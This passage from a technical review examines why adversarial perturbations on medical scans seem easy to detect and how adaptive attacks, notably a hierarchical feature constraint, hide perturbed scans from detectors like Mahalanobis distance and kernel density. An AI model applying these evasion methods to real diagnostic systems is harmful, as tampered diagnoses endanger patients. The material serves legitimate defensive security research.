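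Ma and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the regions that count most towards a given class $c$. It combines the feature maps $A_m$ of the last convolutional layer:

$$H_c=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_m a_{cm}A_m\Big)$$

The weight $a_{cm}$ is the gradient of the logit $l_c$ with respect to the $m$-th map, averaged over the map's cells. The heat maps highlighted the lesion on clean medical images, but areas irrelevant to the diagnosis on perturbed ones. Heat maps for photographs changed less. In one example, the highlighted area stayed on a cat, moving from its ear to its face.

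A few heat maps can show that an attack sometimes draws a network's attention away from a lesion. To learn how often this happens, and whether it is more common on scans than on photographs, researchers would have to measure how much the heat maps overlap with outlined lesions across many images. The maps are also coarse. Each of their 49 cells covers 32 by 32 pixels, which can be larger than a small lesion.

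The changed diagnosis also complicates the comparison between maps. A Grad-CAM map highlights the image regions that support one class. If the clean image's map is drawn for "diseased" and the perturbed image's map for "healthy", the second map has no lesion to highlight as evidence. A clean image of a healthy patient might produce much the same map. Drawing both maps for the same class would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the changed diagnosis.

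Even if attention does move, detectors may be responding to something else. A standard ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all its cells before the final layers. The averages record how much of a pattern the image contains, but not where it is. A detector that uses only features computed after this step can't tell a pattern on the lesion from the same pattern in a corner. It could detect the shift in attention only if the new regions contained different or stronger patterns.

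Watson and Al Moubayed successfully trained detectors on SHAP explanations, which is broader evidence that perturbations change the basis of the diagnosis. But a learned detector can use any difference between explanations, not only a shift away from diseased tissue, and their study included no photographs for comparison.

Ma and colleagues also plotted penultimate features with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions while keeping near neighbours close together. Clean and perturbed medical images formed almost separate groups. Li and colleagues published similar plots, as did Yao and colleagues. These plots support the finding that the features differ, but t-SNE does not preserve long distances, so the gap between the groups is a poor measure of how extreme the perturbed features are.

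### Clean scans that resemble one another

Clinics take scans under controlled exposure and check their quality, and the same anatomy appears in roughly the same place each time. Li and colleagues argue that the foregrounds and backgrounds of medical images therefore overlap heavily from one image to the next, so the features of clean scans form tight clusters and even a faint perturbation moves an image well outside them. They add that a perturbation covers the whole image while a disease affects only part of it, so a clean scan can differ more from its perturbed version than from a scan showing another disease.

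Uniformity among medical scans makes attacks easier to detect only if the attack moves the features further than needed to change the diagnosis, or in a direction in which clean scans hardly vary. Uniformity alone is not enough because if scans resemble one another, scans of different diseases do too, so an attack needs only a small shift to change the diagnosis. If every distance in feature space were halved, including that shift, the attacked image would be just as far from normal relative to the spread of clean scans.

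One comparison in Li and colleagues' results supports their explanation. Guided complement entropy is meant to separate the classes and also make each one more compact. The detector did better with it than with ordinary training, on similar numbers of perturbed scans. But their plot showed some perturbed scans very close to clean ones. A detector would miss these, so they added adversarial training.

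The experiments used only retinal OCT scans, from a collection of 84,495 images of 4,686 patients, or about 18 per patient. Scans of the same eye resemble each other regardless of how carefully a clinic controls exposure, so some of the uniformity may be specific to this collection.

Ma and colleagues describe medical images differently, as having complex biological textures. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss most. On some medical images, the sensitive areas were much larger than on photographs. Ma and colleagues suggest that rich textures make the network sensitive to areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. They concede that this is only a partial explanation, since some photographs have complex textures too.

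The two descriptions can both be true. Every retinal photograph contains an intricate tree of blood vessels, yet one retina looks much like another. Ma and colleagues' account needs a similar distinction, because it combines complex textures in the pixels with simple patterns in the features. A network that only has to separate diseased eyes from healthy ones can discard most of the texture as it computes the features.

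Other evidence fits the uniformity argument poorly. The retinal photographs in Ma and colleagues' study were taken under a variety of imaging conditions, yet their detectors caught perturbed versions almost perfectly. Li and colleagues' detector did much worse, although its scans were more standardised. Yao and colleagues argue that medical images vary so much in their backgrounds and lesions that an attacker has trouble making one image's features copy another's at every layer. None of the three groups reports the most direct test, which would compare the spread of clean features in scans and photographs using the same kind of network.

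### A push in a fixed direction

Yao and colleagues' explanation starts with the attack rather than the scans. Suppose a network separates healthy images (class 0) from diseased ones (class 1), and an attacker wants it to call a healthy image diseased. The loss for this target is $J=-\ln p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability the network gives to class 1. The attack changes the pixels to reduce $J$. For each logit, the derivative of the loss is the network's probability minus the desired one:

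$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial l_0}=p_0,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l_1}=p_1-1$$

Raising the penultimate feature $z_n$ by one unit raises $l_k$ by the weight $w_{nk}$. The chain rule then gives the gradient on each feature, using the fact that $p_0=1-p_1$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_n}=p_0w_{n0}+(p_1-1)w_{n1}=(1-p_1)(w_{n0}-w_{n1})$$

The factor $1-p_1$ is always positive and the weights stay fixed during the attack, so the gradient never changes sign, though it can shrink as the attack succeeds. Every step therefore raises the features that count more towards "diseased" than "healthy" and lowers those that count more towards "healthy".

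The result also holds for an untargeted attack, which tries to increase the loss for the correct class. The gradient of that loss is $p_1(w_{n1}-w_{n0})$, and the attack follows it to increase the loss, so it changes the activations in the same direction as a targeted attack. For the CW attack, the gradient is the weight difference until the lead reaches $\kappa$.

The theorem gives the direction in which an attack pushes the features, but not how they actually change. An attack can change only pixels, each of which affects many features at once, and the sign step changes pixels by the same amount whether their effects are strong or weak. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured how the features changed. Those with the largest weight differences tended to change most, and the changes were similar across steps of BIM and across different attacks. An earlier account of the work, *A Hierarchical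 Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2020), used this similarity to explain why a detector trained on one attack can recognise others.

With more than two classes, the direction is less certain. For a target class $c$, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_n}=\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,(w_{nk}-w_{nc})$$

The probabilities $p_k$ change during the attack, so the sum may be positive at one step and negative at the next. It can never become positive if $w_{nc}$ is the largest of the feature's weights, because then no term is positive. The attack always pushes such a feature up. (If $w_{nc}$ is the smallest weight, the attack always pushes the feature down, but ResNet features can't fall below zero, which limits how extreme they can become.)

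In a ResNet-50 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Yao and colleagues found that 159 of the 2,048 penultimate features had their largest weight for the target class. They compared the feature changes at the second and tenth iterations of BIM using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two changes have the same direction. The similarity was 0.830 for those 159 features and 0.675 for all 2,048. In a two-class network, the direction of change is fixed for every feature whose two weights differ, so the number of classes could explain part of the difference between medical and photograph networks.

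### How overshooting creates an outlier

A push in a fixed direction does not alone produce an outlier, since the attack could stop at an ordinary place. Consider a network with only two features, in which the "diseased" weights minus the "healthy" weights are $(2,-1)$ and the constants cancel. The diseased logit then leads the healthy one by $2z_1-z_2$. A healthy image has features $(1,5)$. The features of clean diseased images centre on $(3,4)$, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5 in each direction. If the attack moves the features along the weight difference, each full step adds 2 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second:

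| Steps | Features | Lead of "diseased" | Probability of "diseased" | Distance from diseased mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 5) | −3 | 5% | 4.5 spreads |
| 0.6 | (2.2, 4.4) | 0 | 50% | 1.8 spreads |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 2 | 88% | 0 |
| 3 | (7, 2) | 12 | Over 99.99% | 8.9 spreads |

At 0.6 steps, the features reach the boundary between the two diagnoses. At one step, they match the diseased average, so a detector that measures distance from that average would not flag them. If the clean features follow a bell-shaped distribution, one diseased image in ten lies more than about 2.1 spreads from the average. A detector that flags everything beyond that distance would miss any attack that stopped between 0.6 and about 1.5 steps. At about 1.5 steps, the network assigns a probability of almost 99% to the wrong diagnosis.

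An attack that continues to three steps reaches $(7,2)$, which is $\sqrt{4^2+2^2} \approx 4.47$, or 8.9 spreads, from the diseased mean. Almost no clean image lies that far out. The attack produces an outlier because it overshoots, as BIM and PGD are prone to do when they run for a set number of steps.

Yao and colleagues looked for such extreme values in real networks. They divided each feature in the penultimate layer by its largest value on any clean image, so that no clean image could score above 1. On perturbed images, a few features scored far above 1, and the highest scores rose with the perturbation budget.

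### How far the features can move

If the direction is the same for any two-class network, medical images need some further property to produce larger outliers. Yao and colleagues looked for it with a stress test. They replaced BIM's usual loss with the average activation of one layer, meaning the average of all the numbers that the layer computes. The attack then pushed this average as high or as low as it could, whatever happened to the diagnosis. They ran the test with ResNet-50 on retinal images and CIFAR-10 photographs, at a budget of 1/256. The average activations before and after the upward push were:

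| Layer | Retinal, clean | Retinal, pushed up | Increase | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, pushed up | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.0475 | 0.0842 | 77% | 0.0366 | 0.0432 | 18% |
| 45 | 0.1910 | 0.7306 | 283% | 0.1660 | 0.2030 | 22% |
| 48 | 0.3750 | 2.0480 | 446% | 0.1900 | 0.2640 | 39% |

At layer 48, near the end of the network, the average rose by 1.673 on retinal images but by only 0.074 on CIFAR-10. Pushing the average down also had more effect on retinal images, reducing it by 74% at that layer, compared with 22% on CIFAR-10.

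The conference version of the paper, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2021), reports the same numbers but gives the budget as 8/256. The 2023 paper again gives 1/256, so 8/256 is probably a misprint. Either way, both sets of images had the same budget, so the contrast between them holds.

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which gives an attacker far fewer inputs to change. Yao and colleagues suspect that larger inputs make networks more vulnerable. When they halved each dimension of their 3D brain scans, attacks succeeded less often. Their 2023 version of the stress test added chest X-rays and ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10's, and medical features still moved more.

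Ma and colleagues found a related pattern when they plotted how the loss changed as they moved individual images up to 8/255 in each of two directions. The loss rose very steeply around medical images but stayed fairly flat around photographs. They attribute the steepness to networks that are larger than a simple diagnostic task requires. Like the heat maps, these plots cover only a few examples.

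The stress test also gives some evidence against the idea that medical feature maps are mostly empty. At all three layers, the clean retinal images had a higher average activation than the photographs. This doesn't rule the idea out, because the two networks may use different scales and a few very active cells can produce a high average. But a mostly inactive background can't fully explain the larger percentage increases, because the retinal activations also rose more in absolute terms.

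The test shows how far an attacker can move the features when that is the only goal, but an ordinary attack on the diagnosis may move them less. It also reports raw activations without dividing them by the normal spread among clean images, although most detectors depend on how large the activations are relative to that spread.

### What overshooting leaves unexplained

The CW attack is a useful test of the overshoot explanation because it stops pushing once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. Yao and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the average lead of the top class in each dataset, so the attack stopped pushing once the network was about as confident as usual. At budgets above 4/256, the most extreme features kept growing under BIM but stopped growing under CW, as the overshoot explanation predicts. But five of their six detectors had AUCs of at least 98.8% against CW, on both retinal images and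 chest X-rays, at a budget of only 1/256.

An image can be an outlier without an unusual lead. In the two-feature example, the point $(5,8)$ gives "diseased" a lead of 2, the same as the diseased average, but it is 8.9 spreads from that average, as far as $(7,2)$ is. The gradient does not push the features from $(3,4)$ toward $(5,8)$, because that direction is at right angles to the weight difference. A real attack could still move them in such a direction, because changing thousands of pixels disturbs many features besides the ones that decide the diagnosis. This may be how detectors catch CW images, though the theorem does not cover it.

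FGSM raises a similar difficulty because it takes only one step, so repeated pushing cannot explain why Ma and colleagues' kernel density detector caught it almost perfectly. But that step changes the image by the full amount allowed, and a single large step can overshoot as easily as many small ones.

The theorem also applies to any two-class network with this kind of final layer, including one that separates cats from dogs. Yao and colleagues say this too, and their CIFAR-10 results are consistent with it. When they doubled BIM's budget from 8/256 to 16/256, the kernel density detector's AUC rose from 76.4% to 87.5%. Their argument that medical images are special therefore depends on the stress test, which indicates that the same small change in pixels moves the features of medical images further than those of non-medical images.

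## The case that detection fails against an informed attacker

If a faint perturbation can move a scan's features a long way, an attacker may be able to move them back among the features of clean scans. The argument against detection is that the feature-space signature is left by attacks designed only to fool the classifier, and that an informed attacker can avoid leaving it. The first evidence came from handwritten digits and everyday photographs, two years before the 2019 medical study.

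### Ten detectors that failed on digits and photographs

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first used the CW attack without adapting it to the detectors, and six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported. One of the six was a small network that reads an early layer of the classifier. It caught 99% of images from simpler attacks such as FGSM, but its best version caught only 81% of CW images while wrongly flagging 28% of clean ones. Detection worked far better against the same attack on medical images, where the kernel density detector of Ma and colleagues separated CW images from clean scans perfectly.

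Carlini and Wagner then wrote an adaptive attack for each detector, and all ten failed. They judged a detector by how much larger the average perturbation had to be, measured as Euclidean length, to fool both it and the classifier:

| Detector | Images | Perturbation without detector | Perturbation with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for perturbed images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
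| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Classifier's uncertainty when random parts are dropped | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Network that reads an early layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The uncertainty detector held up best on CIFAR-10, where it forced the attacker to use perturbations about five times as large, though they were still too faint to see. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images, but rewriting the loss raised the attack's success rate to 98%.

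The attacker did not need the defender's exact model either. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the classifier with an extra class on separate halves of the data, then attacked one of them. The resulting images fooled the other copy 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than those needed in the same test on undefended classifiers.

Recent work on photographs has found the same weakness in Mahalanobis distance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied large, visible changes that make an image unrecognisable to people but leave the classifier's answer correct. A Mahalanobis detector set to flag 5% of clean images caught all the altered images, but an attacker who took the detector into account evaded it without making the attack less successful. The study used the same detector, but on changes very different from faint adversarial perturbations.

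### How a uniform dataset can flatter a detector

Some of the ten detectors looked effective only on MNIST, whose images are very similar, each showing a white digit in the middle of a black square. One used principal component analysis, which expresses each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The last patterns had far larger weights in perturbed digits than in clean ones.

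Carlini and Wagner traced the difference between clean and adversarial MNIST images to the border pixels. These are almost always exactly zero in a clean image, but a perturbation usually makes them slightly positive. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consisted mostly of border pixels and accounted for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images, so even a slight change to the border was detectable. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared when they were tested. The detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST, and an attacker could evade it by not changing the last components.

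Kernel density also worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, 80% of CW images had a higher density than the clean photographs they came from, so the detector rated them as more typical. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite for most BIM images, even when BIM stopped at the first error. CW searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which probably disturbs the features less. According to Carlini and Wagner, kernel density worked on MNIST because it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and a similar method was already known to resist attacks on digits.

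Medical images, like MNIST digits, often have areas that are nearly constant across clean images. A retinal photograph is usually a bright disc on a black background, X-rays often have blank margins, and the anatomy hardly moves from one image to the next. Some of the easy detection on scans could therefore come from perturbations in these constant areas. Penultimate features don't record where a pattern is, but they can still respond to faint texture in a region that is normally black. Repeating the detection tests with perturbations confined to the anatomy would show how much these areas contribute.

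Uniformity did help the defender on MNIST. Evading kernel density detection required perturbations 86% larger than fooling the classifier alone, large enough for people to start noticing them. If scans behaved the same way, an attacker might have to choose between being caught by software and being noticed by a person.

### Hiding perturbed scans among clean ones

Yao and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can avoid that choice on medical images. Their attack still aims to change the diagnosis, but it also rewards features that resemble those of clean images with the false diagnosis. The reward, which they call a hierarchical feature constraint, covers every layer of the network because the attacker does not know which layers a detector will examine. It can be added to BIM, PGD, CW and similar attacks.

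The 2021 tests used 3,663 retinal photographs, with or without diabetic retinopathy, and 5,863 chest X-rays, classed as pneumonia or normal. In 2023 Yao and colleagues added 1,486 three-dimensional CT scans of brain haemorrhages, which the classifier sorted by four causes. They trained each detector on clean images and images from an ordinary attack, then tested it on other images perturbed with and without the added reward. Both attacks had a budget of 1/256, about one brightness step. The PGD results below are percentages, with the ordinary attack before each arrow and the evasive one after it. Detection rates are measured at a 10% false-alarm rate.

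| Detector | Retinal AUC | Retinal detection rate | Chest AUC | Chest detection rate | Brain AUC | Brain detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4 → 73.4 | 98.6 → 13.2 | 100 → 82.3 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 61.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
| LID | 99.6 → 73.2 | 98.6 → 35.5 | 100 → 49.1 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 49.3 | 100 → 23.1 |
| Support vector machine | 99.8 → 23.1 | 99.5 → 0.0 | 100 → 5.8 | 100 → 0.0 | 100 → 75.5 | 100 → 51.5 |
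| Neural network | 100 → 58.6 | 100 → 8.2 | 100 → 33.7 | 100 → 0.0 | – | – |

Mahalanobis distance failed most completely. It had caught every image from the ordinary attack, with a perfect AUC on all three kinds of scan. It caught none of the evasive ones, and its AUC fell to 4.2% on retinal images and to zero on X-rays and brain scans.

The evasive attack still changed the diagnosis for 99.5% of the retinal images, 90.9% of the X-rays and all of the brain scans.

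Some detectors stayed above chance. Kernel density still caught half of the perturbed X-rays, and the support vector machine caught half of the brain scans. On retinal images, kernel density's AUC of 73.4% overstates how well it detected attacks. At a 10% false alarm rate, it caught 13.2% of them, while flagging images at random would catch 10%. Most of the perturbed images scored in the upper part of the normal range, slightly unusual but not enough to trigger an alarm.

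The test sets were small. Yao and colleagues' data split implies about 218 retinal images, 322 X-rays and 74 brain scans, so the 51.5% for brain scans is about 38 scans. At least one published figure must also be wrong. For X-rays perturbed with MIM, the table lists an AUC of 8.9% and a detection rate of 46.7% for the support vector machine. But the images it detected scored higher than at least 90% of clean ones, so they alone would raise the AUC to at least 42%. Such errors don't undermine the overall result, because the drops are large for all four attacks in the table and all three kinds of image.

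A larger budget makes an ordinary attack easier to detect, but *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) found the reverse for an attack with the added reward, since more freedom to change pixels also gives the attacker more freedom to arrange the features. Against the evasive attack on retinal images at a budget of 16/256, kernel density had an AUC of 46.2% to 57.5%, close to guessing, and Mahalanobis distance had one of 0.7% to 5.2%. LID still had an AUC of 71.8% to 82.8%, so the larger budget did not help against every detector.

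The detectors were trained only on ordinary attacks, which matters most for the support vector machine and the neural network. They may have failed because the evasive images were unfamiliar, not because those images matched clean ones. The experiment shows that near-perfect detection of ordinary attacks doesn't reliably predict how a detector will perform when the attacker adapts, but it leaves open whether the perturbed features have become indistinguishable from clean ones.

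### What the attacker needed to know

Yao and colleagues gave the attacker no information about the detector, which makes their result more worrying than if the attack had needed the detector's exact settings. But the attacker does need clean images to learn their typical features. Lee and colleagues argued in 2018 that assuming an attacker knows the averages and covariances behind a Mahalanobis detector is a strong assumption, because computing them requires information about the training data.

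For the retinal images and X-rays, that data was public. A hospital's private archive would be harder to obtain, but an attacker may not need much of it. In the MNIST test, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker 5% of the training images and the defender the other 95%. The attack on the kernel density detector still succeeded, with perturbations no larger than before.

The attack also came close to targeting the Mahalanobis detector directly, even though the attacker was assumed not to know the detector. It measures how typical a feature is by a distance closely related to the Mahalanobis score. Kernel density and LID measure typicality in other ways, and their AUCs fell less.

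Yao and colleagues compared their attack with earlier adaptive attacks, this time using BIM at the same budget. One makes an image's features imitate those of a randomly chosen clean image. Two others combine the usual loss with the score of a particular detector, either kernel density or LID. The table gives each detector's AUC:

| Images | Attack | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis distance | Neural network |
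|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal | Imitates a random clean image | 75.1 | 91.7 | 86.1 | 93.7 |
| Retinal | Aimed at kernel density | 51.6 | 90.9 | 86.5 | 95.0 |
| Retinal | Aimed at LID | 87.6 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| Retinal | Yao and colleagues | 74.2 | 78.3 | 6.4 | 60.0 |
| Chest X-ray | Aimed at kernel density | 58.2 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 95.6 |
| Chest X-ray | Aimed at LID | 84.0 | 77.1 | 66.6 | 96.6 |
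| Chest X-ray | Yao and colleagues | 70.8 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 32.6 |

(Yao and colleagues also report results for imitating the closest clean image, and for imitating a random one on X-rays. The first of these on retinal images and the second on X-rays have identical scores for all five detectors, so one row is almost certainly a copying error.)

The attack aimed at kernel density worked better against that detector than Yao and colleagues' attack, reducing its AUC almost to chance on retinal images. The 74.2% AUC under Yao and colleagues' attack therefore overstates how well kernel density would do against an attacker who knew about it. But the targeted attack barely affected the neural network detector, whose AUC was still 95.0%. Yao and colleagues' attack, by contrast, weakened all of these detectors at once, which is an advantage when the attacker can't tell which one is in use.

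The attack aimed at LID is harder to interpret. It left LID with an AUC of 93.4% on retinal images, higher than under the attacks that didn't target it. LID may be hard to evade, or the attack may have used a poor loss, as Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against the uncertainty detector did. A poor loss is more likely, because Yao and colleagues' attack reduced LID to 78.3% without targeting it.

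Attackers without the classifier's parameters had more mixed results. Yao and colleagues trained substitute networks of the same design on the same images, used them to compute perturbations at a budget of 4/256, and tested the perturbations on the original classifier. On retinal images with a ResNet-50 classifier, the Mahalanobis distance detector's score fell from 100% to 9.1%, much as before. On X-rays, its score fell only from 95.4% to 85.9%, and the kernel density detector still scored 89.4%.

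Hiding the perturbations also made them less effective. They changed the diagnosis for 68.2% of the retinal images, down from 83.2% for ordinary BIM, and for 76.4% of the X-rays, down from 85.8%. The substitutes were trained on the same data as the real classifier, so an attacker who had to collect different scans might do worse.

### Scans that look too typical

On X-rays and brain scans, PGD reversed the perturbation's signature in the Mahalanobis score rather than erasing it. The detector's AUC was 0.0%, which means essentially every perturbed scan looked less suspicious than every clean one.

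Yao and colleagues explain that their attack pulls the features closer to the average of clean images than clean images themselves are. Real images are seldom close to the average in every respect. Suppose a network has 2,048 independent penultimate features, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance $M^2$ of a clean image then has

$$\text{mean} = 2{,}048, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2\times 2{,}048} = 64.$$

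A perturbed image at 2,300 lies almost four standard deviations above the mean, so a detector that flags large distances would catch it. An image at 1,800 is almost as far below the mean, but the same detector would rate it as exceptionally safe. A detector that flagged anything below about 1,943 or above about 2,153 would catch both and raise false alarms on only 10% of clean images. Real features are correlated and only roughly bell-shaped, so the actual limits would be different and probably wider.

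Yao and colleagues' detectors could not work this way because they combined the distances from different layers by logistic regression, which can treat either larger or smaller distances in a given layer as evidence of an attack, but not both. The detectors were trained on ordinary attacks, which push the features outwards, so they learned to treat small distances as evidence that an image was clean.

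The published AUCs imply that a two-sided detector would have caught nearly every X-ray and brain scan perturbed with PGD. It would probably have done well on retinal images too, where reversing the score turns an AUC of 4.2% into 95.8%. It would have done worse against the evasive version of CW. Against that attack, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 33.0% on retinal images and 22.4% on X-rays, so many perturbed images had scores within the normal range and the detector would have missed them.

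In a related experiment in 2018, Lee and colleagues made "garbage images" by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a class of CIFAR-10 photographs, first at the penultimate layer alone and then at several layers. Their detector could still tell these images from real photographs, and did so better than the other methods they tested, including LID. Processing each image before scoring it helped considerably. The result suggests that an image with a very small distance can still be detected, but garbage images don't have to resemble a real photograph or scan, so they are probably easier to detect than a faintly perturbed X-ray.

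An attacker could also respond to a two-sided detector simply by aiming for an ordinary distance, neither large nor small. Carlini and Wagner had already done the equivalent against kernel density on MNIST, where their attack stopped rewarding typical features once the image was more typical than half of the training images. Yao and colleagues' attack can move features from far outside the normal range to well inside it, so stopping in between should be possible at any one layer. Doing so at every layer at once, and for several scores, may be harder.

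### Five published medical defences

Yao and colleagues tested mostly general-purpose detectors. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) attacked five defences that other researchers had designed for medical images or tested on them, in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*. The two detectors among them were Li and Zhu's single Gaussian for chest X-rays and Li, Pan and Zhu's mixture of Gaussians, which comes with an adversarially trained classifier. The other three defences are meant to make the diagnosis itself more robust. One averages the answers of several classifiers, one contains a network that removes noise, and one adds layers based on radial basis functions, which respond most strongly to inputs near a learned centre.

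Levy and colleagues rebuilt each defence and attacked it first as its inventors had done, then with an adaptive attack that used the same perturbation budget. In most cases the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. For the denoising network, whose inventors claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, Levy and colleagues used a transfer attack. The scores are percentages, and higher is safer:

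| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | Retinal OCT | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Several classifiers | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoising network | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Radial basis layers | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |

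For the single Gaussian, the figure appears to be the detector's own accuracy. Levy and colleagues set the detector to flag 5% of clean X-rays, which matches the 95.2% it got right with no attack. It caught 90.4% of ordinary perturbed images but only 4% of adaptive ones, about as many as flagging 5% of images at random would catch. The attack needed only a simplified version of the detector that measures ordinary distance from the clean average and ignores the covariance.

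Levy and colleagues also report that the AUC for this defence fell from 96.9% under the original attack to 0% under the adaptive one. If this AUC describes the detector, the perturbed X-rays were once again too typical, and a two-sided threshold might have caught them. But the same row gives 87.1% for clean images alone, which contain no attacks to detect, so at least some of the figures must describe the diagnosis. This makes the AUC harder to interpret than the 4%.

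The mixture of Gaussians was harder to defeat. The method that had worked against the single Gaussian failed, so Levy and colleagues had to change the diagnosis first and then make the result pass the detector. The defence still scored 19.4% on X-rays and 14.1% on OCT scans, on a measure that combines the detector's performance with the classifier's. Levy and colleagues attribute this to gradients that were harder to compute. If so, a better attack might reduce the scores further, but adversarial training may also have limited how far the features could move within the budget.

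Two of the other results come from modified defences. The published group of classifiers performed poorly on the lung scans available to Levy and colleagues, so they substituted a different network. They did the same for the radial basis layers because they could not obtain the original code. On X-rays under the original attack, their version of the radial basis defence was 50% accurate, compared with 62.3% for a classifier with no defence, so they may not have rebuilt it faithfully. The results for the two Gaussian detectors are more reliable, since Levy and colleagues kept the published designs and obtained similar results to the original papers when they repeated the original attacks.

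*The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2024), the later workshop version, calls the work a "qualitative study". The description is fair, because testing one adaptive attack per defence can prove that a defence is breakable but can't measure how much effort a determined attacker would need.

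## Whether medical images really differ from natural images

A study has to test medical images and photographs under the same conditions to show that perturbed medical images are easier to detect. Ma and colleagues tested only medical images in 2019. For photographs, they cited two earlier papers, in which detectors "often achieve less than 80% detection AUC" against attacks such as FGSM and BIM. The gap they reported could therefore come from the images or from differences in the networks, attacks and test data.

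### The borrowed figures for photographs

The two papers are Feinman and colleagues' 2017 study and the 2018 paper in which Ma and colleagues introduced LID. Both used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their AUCs, in per cent, were:

| Photographs | Detector | FGSM | BIM, stopping at first error | BIM, fixed steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 64.92 | 68.38 | 98.70 | 91.35 |
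| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.38 | 82.51 | 99.78 | 98.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and uncertainty combined | 72.23 | 81.05 | 95.41 | 92.17 |
| SVHN | Kernel density | 70.39 | 77.18 | 99.57 | 87.41 |
| SVHN | LID | 97.61 | 87.55 | 99.72 | 97.60 |
| SVHN | Density and uncertainty combined | 89.04 | 82.12 | 99.91 | 92.82 |

(The combined detector is Feinman and colleagues'. The other rows come from the LID paper.)

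Only five of the 24 scores are below 80%, all of them for FGSM or for the version of BIM that stops at the first misclassification. The medical study ran BIM for a fixed 40 steps, so its results should be compared with those for fixed-step BIM on photographs, where every detector scored at least 95%. Most of the gap for BIM therefore comes from comparing two versions of the attack.

The LID results do not support the claim that perturbations on medical images are easier to detect. LID scored lower on X-rays and skin images than on either set of photographs for all three attacks that can be matched. Against FGSM, for example, it reached 78% on X-rays and 65% on skin images. Kernel density did much better on medical images against FGSM, scoring at least 99% on every kind, compared with 65% and 70% on photographs. It also did better on medical images against CW, though the studies used different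 versions of that attack.

A detector based on the classifier's uncertainty did worse on medical images than on natural ones. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 97.32% against fixed-step BIM. When Yao and colleagues tested it against PGD, a very similar attack, it reached only 61.9% on retinal images and 49.2% on chest X-rays, which is no better than guessing.

The tests on photographs were slightly harder in one respect, because detectors had to tell perturbed images from noisy ones as well as clean ones. The medical study describes a comparison with clean images only. Including noisy images probably made little difference to detection by kernel density. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, FGSM images had a lower density than the original photograph in 70.1% of cases and than its noisy version in 69.6%.

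The choice of network and attack settings probably mattered more. In 2018, a year before the medical study, Lee and colleagues published results for CIFAR-10 using a 34-layer ResNet instead of the LID paper's 12-layer network. LID's AUC against FGSM was 99.69%, compared with 82.38% in the LID paper on the same photographs. Mahalanobis distance reached 99.94% against FGSM and 99.57% against BIM. These scores are about as high as the medical ones, and Ma and colleagues do not mention them.

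Large perturbations may explain part of this success. Lee and colleagues report that FGSM changed the most-altered pixel in each image by 0.25 on average. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of the brightness scale, or about 64/255. If they had standardised the pixel values, as researchers often do, the change would be smaller but still far above the 1/255 typical of medical tests. Against CW, which made smaller changes, LID reached 82.23% and Mahalanobis distance 95.84%.

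The perfect scores in the medical study's cross-attack test are no better for comparison, because those detectors had trained on the test images. The LID paper reported a similar test on CIFAR-10 but kept the test images separate. Detectors trained on FGSM reached 89.71% (kernel density) and 91.61% (LID) against fixed-step BIM. Comparing these figures with the medical study's 100% would mostly measure the difference in test design.

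### Uneven classes in the chest X-rays

The chest X-ray classifier in the medical study correctly classified 93.99% of clean images, but its AUC for diagnosis was only 61.25%. This is possible only if one class is much larger than the other. For example, if 94% of the X-rays were healthy, a classifier that called every X-ray healthy would be 94% accurate but have an AUC of 50%.

Ma and colleagues do not report the class sizes, but the two figures put a limit on them. Let $p$ be the share of test X-rays in the rarer class, $t$ the share of those that the classifier gets right, and $s$ the share it gets right in the commoner class. Then

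$$pt+(1-p)s=0.9399,\qquad ts\le 0.6125$$

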